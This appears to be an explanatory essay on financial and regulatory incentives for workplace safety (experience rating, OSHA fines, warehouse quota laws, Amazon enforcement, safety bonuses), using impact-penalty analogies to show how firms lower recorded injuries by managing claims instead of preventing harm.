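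The law acted like a heavier impact penalty on the firm, but the miner decided whether to set the props, and his piece rate still rewarded speed. Employers could control other hazards more easily. Foremen could watch machine workers, and manufacturers could put guards on blades and gears. Chelius found that deaths from machinery fell after the laws changed, although Buffum's reanalysis found a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. Buffum also found fewer railroad accidents after a 1906 federal liability law.

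Better reporting may explain some of the rise in coal deaths, though deaths are hard to hide. There is also some doubt about whether compensation makes workers careless. Huet-Vaughn and Benzarti (2020), in *Modern US Workers' Compensation and Work-Related Injury*, found no evidence that recent changes in the generosity of state programs affected injuries. But probably few of those workers were both paid by the piece and as much in control of their own safety as a coal loader, so the coal result could still be right.

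Fishback and Kantor argue that miners were not worse off, because they chose to trade safety for higher earnings. Their argument requires that miners understood the risk and had a real choice about it. Nonunion coal workers paid for part of their new benefits through lower wages.

### Premiums that rise with claims

Many insurers use *experience rating*, charging a firm more when its past claims cost more than those of similar firms. Ontario's program used a *rating factor*, the share of the difference that the firm pays or gets back. If similar firms' claims average $100,000 and one firm's claims cost $150,000, that firm pays a surcharge of $20,000 at a factor of 40 percent, or $40,000 at 80 percent. A firm whose claims cost $50,000 less than average gets a rebate of the same size.

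In experience rating, the rating factor works much like λ, and the average for similar firms is the baseline. Unlike an impact penalty that counts every change as harm, experience rating rewards a firm for having fewer injuries than that average.

The best evidence comes from North-Picardy, a French region where firms' charges for musculoskeletal disorders among their workers rose suddenly. Before 2007, the regional insurance office seldom charged firms for these disorders. In 2004 it recognized 1,536 cases but charged only 441 to firms' accounts. The national office then made it follow the standard rule. *Experience Rating, Incidence of Musculoskeletal Disorders and Related Absences* (Lengagne and Afrite, 2015) compared workplaces there with similar ones elsewhere. Between 2008 and 2009, after firms had learned of the change, cases fell by 15 percent and days of absence by 14 percent relative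 to the comparison group. The effect was clear only in sectors where these disorders were common.

The firms had not chosen the new rule, so the price increase probably caused the drop. It is less clear that the work became safer. Lengagne and Afrite could not tell whether firms had prevented injuries, disputed more claims, pressured workers not to report injuries, or got rid of people likely to be hurt. Musculoskeletal disorders often develop slowly, so prevention alone might not have reduced them by 15 percent so quickly.

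Evidence from California points the same way. *Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that claims fell 17 percent more among employers in their first year of experience rating than among similar employers outside the system. After an employer's rating went from better than average to worse than average, its claims fell more than those of other rated employers, and the gap reached 8 percent by the third year. A firm's claims tend to fall after an unusually bad year anyway, so the researchers measured the change from a later year that had not affected the rating. But they worked for the state's insurance rating bureau, and they counted claims, which can fall without any change in injuries.

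*Update on a systematic literature review on the effectiveness of experience rating* (Tompa, Cullen and McLeod, 2012) found moderate evidence that experience rating reduces injuries. Six studies linked its introduction to fewer injuries, and seven linked stronger rating to fewer and less severe injuries. *A critical review of literature on experience rating in workers' compensation systems* (Mansfield, MacEachen and colleagues, 2012) objected that many studies drew large conclusions from indirect measures. Experience rating seems to reduce the harm insurers record, and some of that reduction probably comes from preventing injuries, but nobody can say how much.

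### Cheaper ways to lower the count

Firms penalized for injuries may manage claims instead of preventing injuries. *Experience rating focuses on post-injury practices, IWH study suggests* (Institute for Work & Health, 2012) describes a study of 21,558 Ontario firms between 1998 and 2007. Firms with a higher rating factor had fewer lost-time claims, but more claims with no lost time and no fewer claims for permanent impairment. They also had more denied claims, and more claims that reopened after the three years in which costs affected their premiums.

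Some of this may have helped workers, since a person with a sore shoulder may prefer a seated job to staying home. The researchers could not separate good accommodation from cost-cutting. But if the penalty had prevented many serious injuries, permanent impairments should have fallen too. *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation*, which also used data on 21,558 Ontario firms, examined a large increase in the rating factor in 2004. Claims of all the main types fell afterward, but in line with existing trends.

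The invented warehouse shows why a higher charge per injury may not help. Suppose the firm earns one cent of profit per item and runs each of its 100 posts for 2,000 hours a year. Slowing from 350 items an hour to 300 would prevent seven injuries and lose about 10 million items, or $100,000 in profit, which is about $14,000 per injury prevented. If the insurer charges for every injury, a charge above that amount makes the firm slow down.

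Suppose an insurer charges a firm only for lost time, and giving an injured worker a seated job costs the firm $3,000. Once the charge per lost-time claim exceeds $3,000, the firm will give every injured worker a seated job and have no lost-time claims left to reduce. Raising the charge further, even to $1 million, won't make the firm slow production. A larger λ leads to prevention only when prevention is the cheapest way to reduce what the penalty counts.

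Discouraging claims can be cheaper still. Institute for Work & Health's *Claim suppression study in B.C. finds under-claiming of work injury* (2021) estimated that 4 to 13 percent of injured workers in British Columbia experienced *claim suppression*, meaning pressure or inducement from an employer not to claim. Suppression explains only some of the missing claims, since 54 percent of the surveyed workers who had lost at least two days to an injury made no claim, most often because they didn't know they could or thought it wasn't worth the time. The study also didn't show that experience rating caused the suppression, though experience rating does give employers a reason to suppress claims.

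### Fines that are smaller than the gain

Inspectors can fine a firm for a safety hazard before anyone is hurt. In 2024 the maximum federal fine for a serious violation was just over $16,000. The invented firm earns about $2,000 a week more at 350 items an hour than at 300, so it could recover the maximum fine in about eight weeks. If an inspector imposed that fine once every ten years, it would cost the firm an average of about $1,600 a year, compared with about $100,000 a year in extra earnings.

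The fine is for each violation, not each injury. Once the firm has paid, another injury from the same hazard brings no further fine unless inspectors return. Similarly, under the impact measure that gives the maximum penalty for one broken vase, the agent can break the rest with no added penalty.

Fines for repeat and willful violations can be about ten times as high. A federal bill on warehouse quotas would go further, with fines of up to $76,987 for some violations and $769,870 for repeat or willful ones, according to Fisher Phillips' *Will Trend to Limit Warehouse Production Quotas Go National?* The lower maximum is still less than the invented firm gains in a year, but the higher one is more than it gains in seven years.

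Small fines still seem to reduce injuries. *Systematic review of the prevention incentives of insurance and regulatory mechanisms* (2007) found strong evidence that firms have fewer injuries after they receive citations and penalties. It found limited or mixed evidence that inspections prevent injuries, or that penalties on one firm deter others. The fine itself may matter less than having an inspector identify a hazard and order the firm to fix it.

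A much larger increase in the expected cost of accidents can slow the work itself. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* studied mines in states where a disaster had recently occurred, on the assumption that a nearby disaster makes future accidents more costly. In the second year after a disaster, productivity was 11 percent lower and accident rates were 18 to 80 percent lower. The lost productivity was worth about two and a half times the safety gained, by published estimates of the value of a life and the cost of injuries. If those estimates are right, λ had arguably become too high. Miners and managers may also have become more careful because the disaster frightened them, an effect that a fine would not have.

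### Limits on hours and pace

A cap on hours or pace protects workers without anyone deciding what an injury is worth. It can also work when workers hide their injuries, because an inspector checks hours or pace instead of the injury log, and warehouse scanners already record pace.

The best evidence is on limits to working hours. In a fuse factory that Vernon studied, women had far fewer accidents on a ten-hour day than on a twelve-hour one. There is less evidence on limits to the pace of work. Under the American limits on poultry line speed, a plant could obey the limit on its main line and still overload its workers by hiring too few of them.

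A cap also gives a firm no reason to do better than the limit. If the law capped the invented warehouse at 300 items an hour, nine people in every 100 would still get hurt each year, and the firm would gain almost nothing by preventing those injuries. A price on each injury would encourage it to try, so a cap and a price could work well together.

### What the warehouse laws require

Seven states have passed laws on warehouse quotas: California, New York, Minnesota, Washington, Oregon, Connecticut and Rhode Island. The laws mainly require employers to tell workers their quotas, and most also protect breaks, but none sets a maximum number of items per hour.

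| Law | Written notice of quotas | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 701 (2021) | Yes | A quota may not prevent workers from taking meal and rest breaks, using the restroom or following safety rules |
| New York's Warehouse Worker Protection Act (2022) | Yes | A quota may not interfere with breaks or restroom use |
| New York's Warehouse Worker Injury Reduction Act (2024) | No | Employers must look for risks of musculoskeletal disorders and reduce them |
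| Connecticut's law (2026) | Yes | Protects meal breaks and restroom use, and restricts how employers measure output |
| Rhode Island's law (2026) | Yes, when the worker is hired | The bill as introduced also protected breaks and restroom use |

*Governor McKee Ceremonially Signs Warehouse Worker Protection Act* (Rhode Island Governor's Office, 2026) describes the state's law mainly as a requirement to communicate clearly. New York's 2024 act comes closer to limiting the pace of work, because an ergonomic review could lead an employer to slow a task, but the act doesn't set a pace.

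Protecting breaks slows the work only slightly. A picker with a quota of 300 items an hour must handle 2,700 in a nine-hour shift. If the employer now has to allow her ten minutes for the restroom, her total falls to 2,650 at the same hourly rate. The employer can get the 50 items back by raising the quota to 306 an hour.

Connecticut goes furthest in restricting quotas. *Warehouse Quota Notice Laws*, an analysis by the employment law firm Littler, explains that an employer there may not judge output over less than a full workday or set a standard solely by ranking workers against one another. Under a daily standard of 2,250 items, a picker could handle 300 an hour for the first half of a nine-hour shift and 200 an hour for the second, and still meet the standard. An hourly target of 250 would have put her below target for the whole second half. The employer could still raise the daily standard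 to 3,000.

The rule on ranking seems to fit Amazon's practice closely. Connecticut counts a ranking system as a quota, so Amazon would have to give notice even if, as it argues, it only compares employees with their peers (Carrier Management, 2022). But the ban covers standards based solely on ranking, so a rule that flagged only people who were both among the slowest and below half the expected rate might still be legal.

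These notices show a picker her employer's objective, but not how many people were hurt meeting it. Connecticut also requires employers to keep records of quotas and work speed for three years. If researchers could match those records with injury data, they could study the effect of targets on injuries, which Amazon's Core AI team could not do.

It is unclear whether the laws have reduced injuries. Connecticut's law took effect in July 2026, too recently to judge. Amazon's national injury rate has fallen since 2021, but that figure includes states without such laws. A better test would compare similar warehouses in states with and without a law, before and after it took effect.

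### Enforcement against Amazon

In 2024 California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon about $5.9 million, alleging that two warehouses had failed to give workers written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed the fine, which was $100 for each of roughly 59,000 violations. It was larger than a typical safety penalty, but a firm could avoid such a fine by handing out the notices and keeping the same pace of work.

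In January, OSHA's *Federal safety inspections at three Amazon warehouse facilities find company exposed workers* (2023) announced citations at sites in Florida, Illinois and New York for exposing workers to ergonomic hazards. In August, OSHA's *Federal inspectors again find ergonomic hazards, inadequate medical care* (2023) reported similar problems in New Jersey. Amazon rejected the January findings, telling BTPM (2023), a New York public broadcaster, that the charges "don't reflect the reality of safety at our sites" and that its injury rates had fallen by 15 percent between 2019 and 2021.

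In the December 2024 settlement, Amazon agreed to pay $145,000 and take ergonomic measures across the company. The payment is trivial for a company of Amazon's size, and about a fortieth of California's fine over missing notices. Any protection for workers will come from the required measures, which act as a constraint. In July 2024, a judge had rejected Washington State's attempt to enforce its own ergonomic citations.

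New York is testing its two laws at JFK8, an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island with about 6,000 workers. In October 2026, a coalition of labor and community groups asked the state to investigate, according to the Teamsters' *Coalition Demands New York Department of Labor Investigate Amazon Safety Violations* (2026). The state's labor department opened an investigation in early November. Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable* reports that JFK8 workers say little has changed and accuse Amazon of sidestepping one law and ignoring the other.

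Both accounts come from the union's side, since the Teamsters represent the workers' union and the Open Society Foundations fund its work. Opening an investigation doesn't show that Amazon broke the law. Amazon has long said that it has no quotas. That could matter under the 2022 act, but it would be a weaker defense under the 2024 act, which concerns injury risks whether or not an employer sets a quota.

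### Rewards for speed and rewards for silence

The fourth instrument changes what earns the reward. Swedish forestry companies did this when they replaced piece rates with hourly pay, and accidents fell. Congress's stopwatch ban was only a partial change of this kind, because managers could still demand the same output.

Some employers keep the reward for output and add another for safety, such as a bonus when nobody gets hurt. In the British Columbia survey, 41 percent of workers who described claim suppression said their employer rewarded injury-free workplaces, compared with 6.4 percent of other respondents. The rewards may not have caused the suppression, since an employer that wants to keep its claims low might both offer rewards and suppress claims. But the rewards do give workers a reason to hide injuries. If each member of a 20-person crew gets $50 for a month without a reported injury,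 one worker who reports a sprained wrist costs the crew $1,000.

Hourly pay removes a reason to hurry without giving anyone a financial reason to hide injuries. But an employer can bring the pressure back with a quota, and the warehouse laws passed so far still let employers decide how high to set it.
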